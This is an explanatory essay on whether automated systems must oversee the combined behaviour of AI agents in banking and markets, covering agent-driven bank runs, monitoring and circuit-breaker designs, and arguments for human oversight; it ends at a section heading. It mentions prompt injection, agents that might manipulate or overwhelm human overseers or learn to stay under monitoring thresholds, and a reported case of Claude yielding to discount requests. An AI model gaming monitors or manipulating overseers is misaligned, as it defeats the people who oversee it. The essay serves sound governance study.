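# Whether Automated Systems Will Be Needed to Oversee the Combined Behaviour of Other Automated Systems

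## What the question asks

Automated oversight means using computer systems to watch other computer systems and to correct or stop them. It matters to AI governance, the field that studies how societies should control artificial intelligence, because software now takes actions as well as answering questions. Programs trade shares, set prices, pay bills and place orders for people and firms. Each action may be harmless on its own, but thousands of them together can drain a bank or push a market down. People disagree about whether human supervisors can notice such harm in time to act, or whether other automated systems will have to do it.

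### Terms

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as buying things, making payments, sending messages or running code, whereas a chatbot only produces text. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes today's agents as large language models (the systems behind chatbots) with tools attached. A tool is a function the model can call, for instance to read a file, send an email or transfer cryptocurrency. An agent's tools determine its action space, Stein's term for the set of things it can do in the world. For example, an agent with no tool for moving money can give its owner bad financial advice but cannot lose the money directly. How much an agent does without asking anyone depends on its configuration.

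Aggregate behaviour is what many systems produce together, such as a price, a bank run or a concentration of ownership. It is a property of the whole group, so an inspector could examine every member without finding it.

Oversight means watching a system, judging what it does and having the power to correct or stop it, whereas monitoring means only watching. In *Agents of change*, a speech for the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) asked whether the financial system can "observe and contain" the behaviour of trading agents. Monitoring would be enough to observe that behaviour, but containing it requires oversight.

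An automated overseer is a system that watches other systems and may intervene, such as by halting or limiting them. The simplest case is a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically pauses or slows activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. A circuit breaker is also a codified rule, meaning one precise enough for a machine to apply, so it could be classed under either of two remedies in dispute, automated overseers or codified rules. Most of the disagreement is about overseers that would have to judge situations for which nobody had set a threshold.

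Activity happens at machine speed if it finishes before a person could notice it, understand it and respond. The threshold depends on how quickly people can respond, so a ten-minute event happens at machine speed if the responsible person needs an hour to work out what is happening.

### Checking one agent and watching many

Overseeing agents involves two tasks that need different information. The first is to check whether an agent is genuine, whether its owner consented and whether its action falls within its limits, all of which can be checked from the agent's own record. The second is to monitor the combined effects of many agents, which requires tracking totals, prices and patterns across all of them that no single record contains.

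Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, discussed both tasks in Milan on 16 November 2026, in his *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (2026). According to Infobae's Spanish-language report, *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026), Barr said that large banks already find AI agents attempting transactions in customers' accounts, and that the banks cannot confirm whether the agents are genuine or whether the customers agreed. He named no banks and gave no count of incidents. His remedies mainly concern individual agents: strict authentication, explicit consent for each specific action, technical limits on what an agent can do, and requirements that agents respect rules and values.

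Barr also warned about agents that would pass all of those checks. Until now, a customer has had to order each transfer. An agent could detect a better rate elsewhere, or a sign of trouble at the bank, and move the money at once. If many customers used similar agents, Barr said, the withdrawals could speed up bank runs until they unfolded within minutes, faster than banks manage their cash or regulators can step in. In the Reuters report carried by CNA, he applied this even to legitimate agents. Barr was speaking for himself, not for the Federal Reserve's board, and he was describing a possibility and reported no such run.

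People often discuss the oversight of individual systems together with the oversight of their combined behaviour, and may assume that a remedy for one also solves the other. FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* reports that at a US Senate hearing in November 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego asked a Treasury nominee who should answer for an unauthorised transfer by a rogue agent, and then what should happen if risk-seeking agents set off a run on banks. The nominee took no definite position on either question. At about the same time, the Bank Policy Institute, a banking industry group, argued that agents should not yet have access to accounts because of prompt injection, an attack in which a fraudster plants instructions that the agent then follows. A perfect defence against prompt injection would protect each account from such attacks but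 would not make the bank run Gallego described any less likely.

Trading firms' existing safeguards also mostly check single systems. FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by an industry standards body for wholesale markets, lists price collars, maximum order sizes and limits on the size of a model's position. These controls are separate from the AI model and apply before its orders reach the market. They limit what one firm's model can do, but a hundred firms' models can all sell at once while each stays within its limits. *AI in Capital Markets*, from the Dutch markets regulator AFM, asks whether supervisors should have further powers to act when interactions between models disrupt a market.

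### An illustrative example

A hypothetical bank holds $10 billion in deposits, and savers' agents manage $3 billion of that. The bank keeps $2 billion in cash that it can pay out at once and has lent or invested the rest. Every agent follows the same sensible instruction to move the money whenever a rival pays a quarter of a percentage point more.

One morning a rival raises its rate by that much. Within ten minutes the agents order withdrawals of the whole $3 billion, but the bank can pay only $2 billion. If the withdrawals come at an even pace of $5 million a second, its cash runs out after six minutes and forty seconds.

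Suppose each of these savers has $10,000 in the bank. There are then 300,000 savers, each of whom would gain $25 a year by moving. Each transfer takes one part in 200,000 of the bank's cash. None is fraudulent, unusually large or against the owner's wishes, and an inspector who reviewed them one by one would approve them all. Each agent has served its owner well. The loss falls on savers whose orders arrive after the 200,000th, savers who use no agent, and the bank's borrowers.

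The arithmetic generalises. Write *D* for deposits, *s* for the share that agents manage, *f* for the fraction of that share that leaves before the bank can raise more money, and *C* for ready cash. The bank runs out when

*f* × *s* × *D* > *C*.

With *D* at 10 billion, *s* at 0.3 and *C* at 2 billion, the bank fails once *f* passes two thirds. If agents managed less than a fifth of its deposits, it would survive even if they all left. So the danger depends on both how many savers use agents (*s*) and how alike the agents are (*f*). Agents with different triggers, such as some that wait for half a point and some that check rates only once a week, would leave gradually. The opposite is correlated behaviour, the tendency of systems with similar training or design to act, or to err, in the same way at the same time.

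The example also shows why the speed of an outflow matters, apart from its size. Matching the rival's rate on the agents' $3 billion would cost the bank $7.5 million a year, a modest price for staying open. The bank's treasurer could probably notice the outflow, find its cause and get a new rate approved and published within two days, but would have less than seven minutes.

The agents savers use today cannot yet do this. Meta's consumer agent Muse, launched on 8 September 2026, connects to bank accounts through Plaid, a financial data network. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* notes that Plaid's announcement describes sharing balances and transactions with Muse, but not Muse moving money between banks. Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the asset manager Apollo, wrote that month that such agents could soon move household cash from checking accounts paying 0.1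 percent on average into accounts paying 3.3 to 5 percent. He forecast heavy losses for banks if every household used an agent. Citi analysts expect any shift to be gradual. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, cites technical hurdles and depositors' inertia as reasons not to expect a mass movement of deposits any time soon.

Savers are slow to move their money, and already pass up gaps far wider than a quarter of a point. But agents remove that inertia once savers switch them on. The objection is therefore a reason to doubt that a run of this kind will happen soon, though a much weaker one if many savers have agents.

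Most of the published estimates concern a slower process. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI could soon get you more interest on your money* cites a Reuters analysis of more than 500 US banks, which estimated that if $3.8 trillion in savings moved into accounts paying 4 percent, banks would owe another $79 billion a year in interest, enough to wipe out the net income of 32 of them. People could monitor and respond to that lasting squeeze on profits at their own pace, so the question of automated overseers arises only in the ten-minute version.

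### How far agents act today

The broadest evidence on what agents do comes from Stein, who collected 177,436 agent tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. The tools all use the Model Context Protocol, the leading open standard for connecting AI models to outside software. Stein sorted them into tools for perception (reading data), reasoning (analysing it) and action (changing something, such as a file or a bank balance), and estimated use from the download counts of about 42,000 of them. Software development accounted for 67 percent of the tools and 90 percent of the downloads. Over the sixteen months, action tools' share of use rose from 27 to 65 percent.

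Most of those action tools serve medium-stakes work such as editing files, but Stein identifies financial transactions as a fast-growing area where the stakes can be high. The number of tools also depends less and less on how quickly people can write them. Developers used AI assistance to build 6 percent of new servers, the small programs that package the tools, in January 2025 and 62 percent in February 2026.

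Stein had data on tool downloads but could not observe whether anyone's agent went on to call a given tool. Stein also discusses harms that appear only in combination, such as "agent bank runs", but considers these structural risks still mostly theoretical. The data end in February 2026, which is a long time ago at the current pace of AI development.

In professional trading, people still control the decisions. FMSB reported in February 2026 that AI mostly supplies inputs, such as price and volume forecasts, to larger trading systems that human traders supervise and can intervene in. It found no fully autonomous AI, described AI-to-AI interaction as "not yet a reality", and did not expect firms to hand supervision to AI in the near term. Breeden said in June that trading firms use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but she cited the FMSB review, so her statement is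 not independent evidence. FMSB based its findings on conversations with its own members.

Later reports describe a similar division of labour. In S&P Global's *AI Enters the Investment Workflow*, from October, investment firms said that AI summarises research and reviews documents, while people make the decisions. Traders said much the same in November in St. Clair's (2026) *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*, though they have a stake in whether software can replace them. Barr also said that, as far as he knew, nobody yet used generative AI at scale to trade autonomously.

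The clearest exceptions are among small investors. The trading platform Moomoo opened to customers' agents in April 2026. In Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds*, its US chief executive estimates that agents could execute about 20 percent of its volume by the end of the year, though this is a forecast from a company selling the service. The Daily Upside's *From Research Assistant to Portfolio Manager* describes an exchange-traded fund, launched in summer 2026, in which an AI agent makes the investment decisions with no portfolio manager choosing among its suggestions.

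FMSB notes that many firms already rely on automated processes for most of their trading decisions, and they did so before language models existed. Finance therefore has years of experience with people supervising fast machines, but very little with AI agents that plan for themselves. Breeden said that in shopping and payments, agents have mostly made recommendations and people have carried out the purchase, but technology and payment firms are working to automate that last step. She thought that relying on a human in the loop, a person who must approve an action before it takes effect, was unlikely to be realistic for everything agents do.

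### The argument in five premises

The argument for automated overseers starts from Breeden's remark but goes much further than she did. It has five premises.

1. AI agents will carry out much economic activity at machine speed and in great volume.
2. People cannot follow activity of that speed and volume closely enough to correct it in time.
3. Serious harm can arise from the aggregate behaviour of agents even when each agent acts acceptably.
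4. Automated overseers can detect such harm as it forms and stop it.
5. Nothing else suffices to prevent it.

If all five are true, anyone who wants to prevent the harm needs automated overseers.

Premise 1 is a forecast, and the evidence on current use supports its direction better than its scale. The deposit example supports Premise 3, but proves only that what the premise describes is possible. Experiments on herding and collusion among trading algorithms test whether it happens. Premise 4 requires more than detection. An overseer at the bank could easily have seen $5 million a second leaving, but it would also have had to decide whether to slow the withdrawals. A freeze in response to a false alarm might frighten savers who had never looked at a rival bank's rate.

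The claim that automated oversight is needed depends on premise 5. The bank in the example could have kept $3 billion in cash, though it would then have lent less. A rule could have made agents' transfers wait a day. Either measure would have saved the bank without an overseer, so a defender of premise 5 has to show that such measures fail in general or that their drawbacks outweigh their benefits.

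Five positions on automated overseers differ over these premises. Those who think them necessary accept all five. Those who would keep oversight with people deny premise 2, arguing that human supervisors can keep pace where it matters if institutions give them the time, tools and authority. Advocates of codified rules accept that the problem is real but deny premise 5, arguing that rules that settle in advance who gets what and what participants may do could replace much of the monitoring. Advocates of slower deployment argue that the speed and volume in premise 1 are a choice, and that firms and governments can delay them until institutions have adapted. Those who expect automated oversight to fail deny premise 4, arguing that overseers would share the errors of the systems they watch, or would end up protecting a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want.

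## The case for automated overseers

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out the fullest case for automated overseers in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025). They expect AI agents to form their own economic layer, buying services from one another, bidding for resources and bargaining for their users. Such agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant. The researchers write that real-time human oversight "will often be impossible", so the safeguards have to exist before the agents start trading.

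Advocates of automated overseers cite high-frequency trading as a precedent. Trading programs respond to market signals in fractions of a second, and automated trading played a part in the flash crash of 2010, a sudden market collapse. Advocates expect something similar in ordinary bargaining. If faster assistants negotiate better deals, users will want them. High-frequency trading involves a limited number of specialist firms, but most people might one day have an assistant that haggles for them.

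Etzioni and Etzioni wrote in 2016 about AI systems that check other AI systems. Tomašev and colleagues cite them and apply the idea to a market whose agents have many different owners, calling the overseers oversight agents. They argue that an AI overseer could identify problems as quickly as they arise. They consider such overseers critical, given how many transactions they expect, but add that overseers "cannot be effective on their own" and need a broader system of governance around them.

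The volume of machine decisions can also weaken human oversight. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe how people who must approve a constant stream of these decisions come to trust the output, tire, and start approving by reflex. Eventually they may lose the skill to judge the work at all. Reid and colleagues call this oversight saturation and warn that it can set in long before any failure gets through. A firm could therefore have a person approve every action and still have very little oversight.

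These arguments support an automatic first response to fast failures, but not necessarily one from an AI system. A circuit breaker that compares one number with a fixed limit is also fast. The case for a more sophisticated system depends on how hard it is to detect harm spread across many participants.

### Why no single firm can observe the whole

Agents in such an economy would belong to many people and organisations, so there may be no one with access to the state of the whole system. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how serious this problem is. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent and can inspect them all. Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment, such as an online marketplace, and accept its rules. In open environments, agents meet on the public internet with no governing body. In the last two cases,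 a firm can fully monitor its own agents and still not know whether they are contributing to a harmful pattern. Reid and colleagues call this the population-scale monitoring gap.

Proponents give the example of a market with a few sellers of much the same service, such as insurance or energy. One seller cuts its price slightly, and a large population of shopping agents switches to it at once. The seller responds to the surge by raising its price. The agents all move to the next cheapest seller, which then does the same, and the cycle continues. Each seller would see many customers suddenly arrive and then suddenly leave, while each customer would see a series of small savings. Only someone with data on switching across all the sellers could identify the loop.

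Problems with a shared AI model can go unnoticed in a similar way. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report on AI in retail finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), considers what happens when a widely used model changes because its supplier updates it or its input data drift. Each firm may notice only a marginal change, too small to prompt action. Suppose forty lenders use the same model and, after an update, each wrongly refuses 25 more applicants a month. No lender's figures would look alarming, but together the lenders would wrongly refuse a thousand more people a month.

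Firms may also lack information about their own agents. Legal researchers at Queen Mary University of London trace this to the supply chain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026). A model's developer knows its weaknesses but not how customers will use it. Another company adapts the model for a particular purpose. The bank or broker at the end of the chain knows its own use best but may never learn of the weaknesses. Reed and colleagues conclude that supervising firms after the event becomes ineffective for managing risk. They propose extending regulation to the rest of the supply chain, which an automated monitor would not do by itself.

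A monitor of aggregate behaviour would therefore have to combine data that different parties hold. It would need to know:

- who owns each agent and, ideally, which model the agent runs on;
- the time, size and parties of each transaction;
- the condition of whatever the agents are acting on, such as a bank's ready cash.

The hypothetical bank described earlier could measure its own outflow, but it could not know how many of its savers' agents had the same trigger or whether other banks had similar outflows. Barr's remark that banks cannot confirm which agents are genuine suggests that real banks would struggle even to count the agents.

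Someone must also be able to collect the data. In a federated environment, the marketplace operator can require participants to supply it. Reid and colleagues point out that in open environments no platform sits between the participants, so there is no central place to observe them from and no operator to run the monitor. The case for a monitor is therefore much easier to make for an exchange, a payment network or an online marketplace than for agents on the open internet.

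### How the monitor would work

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) set out the most detailed design in *Distributional AGI Safety*, a second DeepMind paper. They worry not only about market accidents but also that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can perform any task people routinely perform, might first emerge from a network of narrower agents that pool their skills. People might not recognise it at first, because no single agent would have changed. The paper proposes having agents deal with each other inside a controlled market with few, monitored connections to the outside world.

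They propose four layers of defence: market design, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring and oversight, and outside regulation such as liability law and insurance. They expect no single layer to be enough, but say the combination is robust if whatever defeats one layer does not usually defeat the others. The monitor draws on several of these layers and would work in six steps.

The first is identity. Each agent has a cryptographic identifier that nobody else can forge, such as a public key. The agent signs its messages with a matching secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. The market's operator lists the identifier in a central directory and ties it to the verified legal identity of the agent's owner. Every agent, including any created by another agent, needs this link to enter the market.

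Without reliable identities, the monitor's counts would mean little, because one owner could pose as thousands of independent participants, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Reid and colleagues give the example of Moltbook, a social network with more than 1.5 million AI agents, where security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners, or roughly one for every 88 agents. They say the technical standards for agent identity are mature, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials. They compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free, automated security certificates. Credentials are also hard to withdraw, because without a central provider there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might check one that it is no longer valid.

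The second step is a tamper-evident log of what each agent did and the main factors in its decision. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes completely if the text changes at all. Each entry in the log gets a fingerprint that depends on the entry itself and on the fingerprint before it:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁),

where *e*ₙ is the *n*th entry, *h*ₙ its fingerprint and *H* the hash function. If someone later alters the fifth entry, its fingerprint changes, and so does every fingerprint after it. Anyone who kept a copy of the latest one can detect the change.

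This protects a record from later alteration but does not ensure that it was true when written. For markets with several organisations, Reid and colleagues suggest that each keep and sign the records of its own agents. They note that a signature proves only that the participant has committed itself to the record's accuracy, not that the action happened. An investigator could compare the buyer's record of a sale with the seller's, though this would not help if the two had colluded.

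Logs of this kind also raise a question about privacy. Tomašev and colleagues recommend zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets an agent prove, for example, that it has enough money for a purchase without revealing its balance. They mention the advantage that observers would find it hard to link an agent's activities over time, but a monitor of aggregate behaviour has to make those links. The operator could let only the monitor link records, but whoever controlled the monitor would then have an unusually complete picture of everyone's dealings. *Distributional AGI Safety* acknowledges the wider danger that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might capture the central infrastructure and disable it or turn it into a weapon.

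The third step is to compute market-wide measures from the logs. One is the rate of transactions between agents, since a sudden rise can mean that agents are reacting to one another in a loop. Another is the concentration of computing power and other resources. Tomašev and colleagues would also track how quickly agents create new tools.

The most ambitious measure uses a graph in which each agent is a point and each dealing between two agents is a line. A group whose members deal mostly with each other shows up as a dense cluster. Agents with different legal owners may still act as a unit, which a count by owner would miss. Tomašev and colleagues would also look for money moving in circles, for supposedly independent sellers whose prices move together, and for what they call an intelligence core, a stable group of agents that can together solve problems none of them could solve alone. But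 a dense cluster could equally be an efficient supply chain, so an investigator could use the graph to decide where to look, but not to establish that anything is wrong. The methods also come from research on human social networks and would need extending, because agents can be deleted, copied or replaced by other agents acting for them.

The fourth step is to set thresholds for these measures. The researchers would keep the thresholds hidden and change them over time so that agents cannot learn to stay just below them. The fifth is a graded response when a measure crosses its threshold. The mildest responses are local. The system raises transaction costs or limits how often particular fast-moving agents can act. The most severe response is a pause on all non-essential market activity. Stopping an agent also requires stopping the tasks it has delegated to others, so the system has to track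 those tasks too.

The last step is escalation, in which a halt automatically triggers an analysis of what happened. Full activity resumes once the anomaly has been classified and, if necessary, brought under control. Tomašev and colleagues also want a safe way to restart agents when the analysis finds the halt was unwarranted.

The hypothetical bank shows how strong a response might have to be. If a limit slowed withdrawals tenfold, the bank's cash would last 67 minutes, far short of the two days its treasurer needed. To make the cash last two days, the limit would have to cut the outflow from $5 million a second to about $11,600, a 432-fold reduction. If savers held $10,000 each, just over one could leave every second, and the last of the 300,000 would wait three days. A limit strong enough to give people time to decide would therefore feel like a freeze to most savers. A fee might be gentler.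 A $25 charge would cancel the first year's gain from moving, provided the agents' instructions took fees into account.

In that example the bank or the payment system could impose the limit, but many failures would have no such obvious place to intervene. Reid and colleagues write that no single operator can stop a problem that spreads through several marketplaces, identity providers and libraries of AI models. No standards body has brought the operators together to agree on joint halts, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it stopped everyone's business by mistake.

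The DeepMind researchers acknowledge that many of these measures are not yet fully developed. They recommend trying out small agent economies under a regulator's supervision, for example to run a university campus's energy grid or a city's delivery fleet. The design is plausible, but there will be no direct evidence that it works until someone runs such pilots.

### What is left to people

*Virtual Agent Economies* describes an oversight system with three tiers. In the first, AI overseers watch market activity in real time, enforce basic rules directly, and flag anomalies that suggest fraud, manipulation or a risk to the whole system. They pass flagged cases to a second tier of automated adjudication, which can place a temporary hold on an account or transaction while it gathers the relevant data. In the third tier, human experts review only the most complex, novel or high-stakes cases.

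All three tiers rely on a tamper-proof ledger of agents' actions and on audit trails in a standard format that investigators can interpret. Investigators need these because a harmful action can have many causes. Tomašev and colleagues list seven, including faults in the underlying model, malicious requests by users, hacking by other agents, faulty safeguards, and misalignment that develops only through interaction. They think a trusted record would make the question of who is legally liable tractable, though they do not claim the system would settle it.

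How much work this leaves for people depends on two proportions. If agents take *N* actions an hour, the overseers flag a share *a* of them, and the adjudicators escalate a share *b* of those, people receive *N* × *a* × *b* cases an hour. With a million actions, one in a thousand flagged and one in a hundred of those escalated, people would have ten cases an hour, which a small team could handle. If the adjudicators escalated one in ten, there would be a hundred. If the number of actions grew a hundredfold while the number of reviewers stayed the same, the machines would have to flag a smaller share of actions or escalate a much smaller share of the flagged cases.

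The tiers also determine which cases people learn about. If the overseers wrongly classify a pattern as harmless, it never reaches a reviewer. An owner whose account a machine has frozen would want a way to reach a person, so the dispute process that Tomašev and colleagues call for is important.

*Distributional AGI Safety* gives people a larger role. It proposes several independent bodies of trained and certified professionals, with the authority to monitor the market, investigate incidents and intervene without waiting for a machine to refer a case. This is a useful safeguard against errors in the lower tiers, though inspectors could examine only a small sample of the records. Tomašev and colleagues also expect that capable agents might try to manipulate human overseers or overwhelm them with information, and they ask for protections against both.

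However, they would leave some decisions to machines. Before taking on high-stakes tasks, an agent would have to deposit a bond, which it would automatically forfeit if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. An AI judge could also decide whether an agent had completed a job properly, and a smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically, would then release or withhold the payment. The researchers add that these judges would themselves need protection from manipulation, and that independent bodies should provide them and test them strictly.

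### Three meanings of "needed"

People who say that automated overseers are needed can mean three different things. They may mean that human supervisors need them as instruments to detect patterns they would otherwise miss, but would still make the decisions themselves. They may mean that automated systems have to be first responders, which act at once and let people confirm or reverse the action later. Or they may mean that automated systems should be final authorities, whose decisions stand without human review.

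Mills defends using automated systems as instruments. In his foreword he calls it "a necessity" that the FCA have AI-enabled tools to monitor and detect emerging risks across the financial system. He calls this the Agentic Supervisory Model and makes it one of his seven priority recommendations. The tools would analyse trading data from many markets for signs of abuse, look for firms that depend on the same AI models or data suppliers, and combine data on complaints and prices across firms to find harm that can't be seen in any single firm's figures.

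Mills is precise about how far the automation should go. He describes five roles that a person can have in relation to an AI system:

- an operator uses the AI as a tool;
- a collaborator plans and acts together with it;
- a consultant gets options and a recommendation from it, and then decides;
- an approver authorises actions that it has prepared;
- an observer lets it act continuously within agreed limits and monitors the results.

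He recommends that the FCA develop its own AI to the consultant and approver levels, but not to the observer level. At the approver level, for instance, an AI system might draft a request for information from a firm, and a supervisor would decide whether to send it. Human supervisors would make all decisions on intervention and enforcement.

Mills mostly recommends automated monitoring, and someone who wanted humans to remain in charge of oversight could accept nearly all of his proposals. Monitoring suits the problems he has in mind, such as a faulty model update or a new type of fraud, which may take days or weeks to do their damage. It would not stop a ten-minute bank run, because the cash would run out while an approver was still reading the proposed action. It would depend on firms supplying timely data in a standard structure, which he expects smaller firms to find harder. He also warns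 that closer monitoring could discourage reasonable risk-taking unless the FCA sets its tolerances carefully. The decision rests with the FCA's board and executives. According to Deloitte's *The future of AI regulation in UK financial services*, the FCA indicated at the review's launch that it expects to move towards the model.

Breeden also said that AI should transform how central banks monitor risk, by combining many kinds of data to work out how current conditions might go wrong. One possibility is a "digital twin" of the financial system, a computer model in which a central bank could simulate how participants would react to one another. The Bank of England is already experimenting with simulations, with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, to learn which features of AI agents could make them herd.

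She went further and raised the possibility of guardrails like circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. A market-wide circuit breaker would respond first, though it is a simple mechanism that needs no AI. But she presented these guardrails as a topic for research, alongside the alternative of building public policy objectives into the agents' own goals, which would reduce the need for overseers of any kind if it worked. Her remark about the human in the loop led her to conclude only that more sophisticated governance may be needed.

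Reid and colleagues describe how automated systems could respond first to problems in shared markets. In one of their examples, several sellers' pricing agents settle on high prices without communicating. The marketplace monitors prices across all the sellers, and an automatic circuit breaker suspends the agents involved. Within a single firm, they would leave low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy and keep human review for irreversible or high-impact ones. They also want human reviewers to have the authority to stop an agent or undo its actions. Their report sets out options without recommending policy, so it is better evidence that such controls are feasible in principle than that governments must adopt them.

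*Distributional AGI Safety*, by DeepMind researchers, makes the strongest claim, arguing that automated systems have to respond first because only they can act before a fast failure has run its course. It is still cautious, saying that it "may be necessary" to let automated systems stop agents, with human experts reviewing the hardest cases. The forfeited bonds and automatic payments come closest to giving automated systems final authority, but they involve only money, which someone could later refund.

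None of these papers argues that automated systems should have the last word in general, and the need for speed does not justify it. Once a hold on an account has stopped money from moving, people can take hours or days to decide whether the hold was right. The pressure towards final authority comes from volume. If automated systems impose more holds than people can review, most of the holds will stand because nobody has looked at them. Reid and colleagues propose limiting how many cases each reviewer handles in a given period. When the queue exceeds that limit, the firm would have to slow its agents down, pause the less important ones or hire more reviewers. People could then still reverse decisions in practice, but agents could act only as fast as people could check the cases they generate.

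## The case for keeping oversight with people

Defenders of human oversight argue that people should monitor agents' combined behaviour rather than review individual cases. Limiting agents to the speed of human review seems a serious drawback, but defenders reply that people can often track aggregate behaviour without examining any individual transactions.

### Totals can move slowly

Central banks already respond to overall price changes without approving individual prices. Statistics offices collect a sample of prices each month, and the committees that set interest rates typically meet about eight times a year. Employment and market shares also tend to change over months, because hiring takes weeks, staff have notice periods and customers leave a few at a time.

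Part of the explanation is arithmetical. A total changes only by the difference between what flows in and what flows out. Suppose customers of the hypothetical bank make 100,000 transfers a day of $10,000 each, of which 50,500 leave the bank and 49,500 arrive. A billion dollars moves, but the bank loses only $10 million, so its $2 billion in ready cash would last 200 days. If *H* is the distance between the total and the point of danger, and *n* is the net daily flow towards that point, the time available is

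*T* = *H* / *n*.

People can oversee the total themselves if the time available, *T*, is longer than the time they need to measure the total, decide what to do and act. The number of transactions does not matter unless it changes *n*.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a small experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine for a month. Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who pushed for them. The machine lost money, and anyone who looked at the accounts could have seen that without reading Claude's conversations.

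In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the philosopher Bales (2025) writes about harms on a much larger scale, such as falling wages, that emerge from the actions of many agents. He assumes, without arguing for it, that AI will change society slowly enough for people to engage with the changes, at least if they use AI tools and build more agile institutions. Even then, the harms in his scenario may combine into a catastrophe. Slow change gives overseers a chance to act, but they can miss it if no single month looks bad enough to justify acting.

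The main objection is that some totals collapse in minutes. If all 100,000 of the bank's daily transfers were withdrawals, its cash would last two days, or less than seven minutes at the pace of the earlier example. Net flow stays small only while some customers deposit as others withdraw, and correlated agents may all withdraw together.

Agents could speed up changes in totals that move slowly today. An insurer's market share changes gradually partly because few customers compare prices every day, but shopping agents could. Employment would probably still change more slowly, because contracts and notice periods apply whatever software the employer uses. The argument that people can oversee totals because they change slowly is therefore strong for employment and inflation, weaker for market shares, and weakest for bank deposits and share prices.

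### Who decides what counts as harm

Even when a machine can measure a total quickly, someone has to decide whether the result is bad. In the bank example, a monitor could count the 200,000 savers who got their money out and the 100,000 whose agents were too late. But whether the early savers' right to withdraw should have given way to everyone else's interests depends on how people weigh freedom against security, and on who has the authority to impose the answer.

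Even if a machine had excellent judgement, there would still be the question of whether it had the authority to decide. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued this in a post of 25 November 2026, reproduced in full in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He doubts that autocracy produces better or faster decisions than democracy, as its advocates have long claimed, but argues that societies should not give up legitimacy or self-determination even if it does. He argues that the same reasoning rules out government by AI. A central bank governor can be wrong about a bank run and still have the right to decide, because a legislature gave the governor that power and can take it back.

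Supporters of automated overseers can accept all of this and still propose that people set the standard and machines apply it. Legislators might require a pause whenever a bank loses more than a tenth of its deposits in an hour, and a program could enforce that limit without making any value judgement.

Having people set a standard for a program to enforce works well when the standard is a number. It works less well for an instruction such as "stop harmful concentration", because the program would have to decide what "harmful" means in cases that nobody foresaw. The vaguer the standard, the more the program decides. People would also have to keep revising a precise standard, since a limit that protects savers one year might trap them the next.

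### Who answers for the result

Some defenders of human oversight worry most about responsibility. The technologist Jaron Lanier said in a January 2026 debate that "Society cannot function if no one is accountable for AI" (IT Brief UK, *Goertzel & Lanier clash over AI autonomy & control*, 2026). Microsoft took a similar position before AI agents were common. In *Guardrails for the future*, Jose (2023) explained on the company's behalf that accountability is the foundation of its ethical principles. Microsoft holds that people must oversee machines effectively, and that those who design and operate the machines must answer to everyone else.

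A user of Futurium, a discussion site that the European Commission hosts, turned this concern into an attack on automated oversight in *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers* (2026). The post is one person's opinion and not Commission policy. The writer describes a loop:

1. Companies deploy unstable AI systems that work at machine speed.
2. Human reviewers visibly fail to keep up.
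3. The companies describe this as a shortage of oversight, when the underlying trouble is that the systems are unstable.
4. Vendors sell automated oversight built on similar AI models.
5. The companies cite the new oversight as evidence of responsible deployment, and then deploy more systems faster.

The writer uses the term "liability laundering" for a process in which an automated overseer produces a clean report, the company presents it as proof of due diligence, and the regulator accepts it. After a failure, investigators find that a series of automated checks approved the action and that no person judged it. The writer compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated them. AI developers could have a similar conflict of interest if they sold both the systems and the tools that check them.

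The post gives awkward support to human oversight, because its writer thinks human review is already a formality. In the writer's example, a radiologist who signs off a thousand AI readings in a shift is legally liable for them but cannot have examined the images properly. The writer wants more reliable models as the remedy. The post contains little evidence for the loop as a whole. Its main case is the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, whose lawyers filed briefs with AI-generated citations to nonexistent cases. That shows careful professionals can miss AI errors, but it is a single case and doesn't show how often regulators accept empty reports.

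Liability law offers a good reply to the laundering charge. The owner of an agent could remain liable for what it does, whatever an overseer reported, and legislators could bar owners from using a clean automated report as a defence in court. Owners would then have a reason to buy monitors that find problems. The operator of a monitor could likewise be liable for halts the monitor imposed by mistake.

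The reply is weaker for aggregate harm. Suppose the hypothetical bank's failure costs other people $500 million. Split among the 200,000 savers who got out in time, that is $2,500 each, a hundred times the $25 a year that each hoped to gain. The threat of having to pay that much might well stop the run. But each saver was entitled to withdraw their own money, and a court would struggle to find any of them at fault. When harm comes from acceptable conduct, making owners liable does not identify anyone responsible for the whole. This is a reason to give that responsibility to a particular official or public body that can be questioned, overruled or dismissed.

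### Human oversight in EU law

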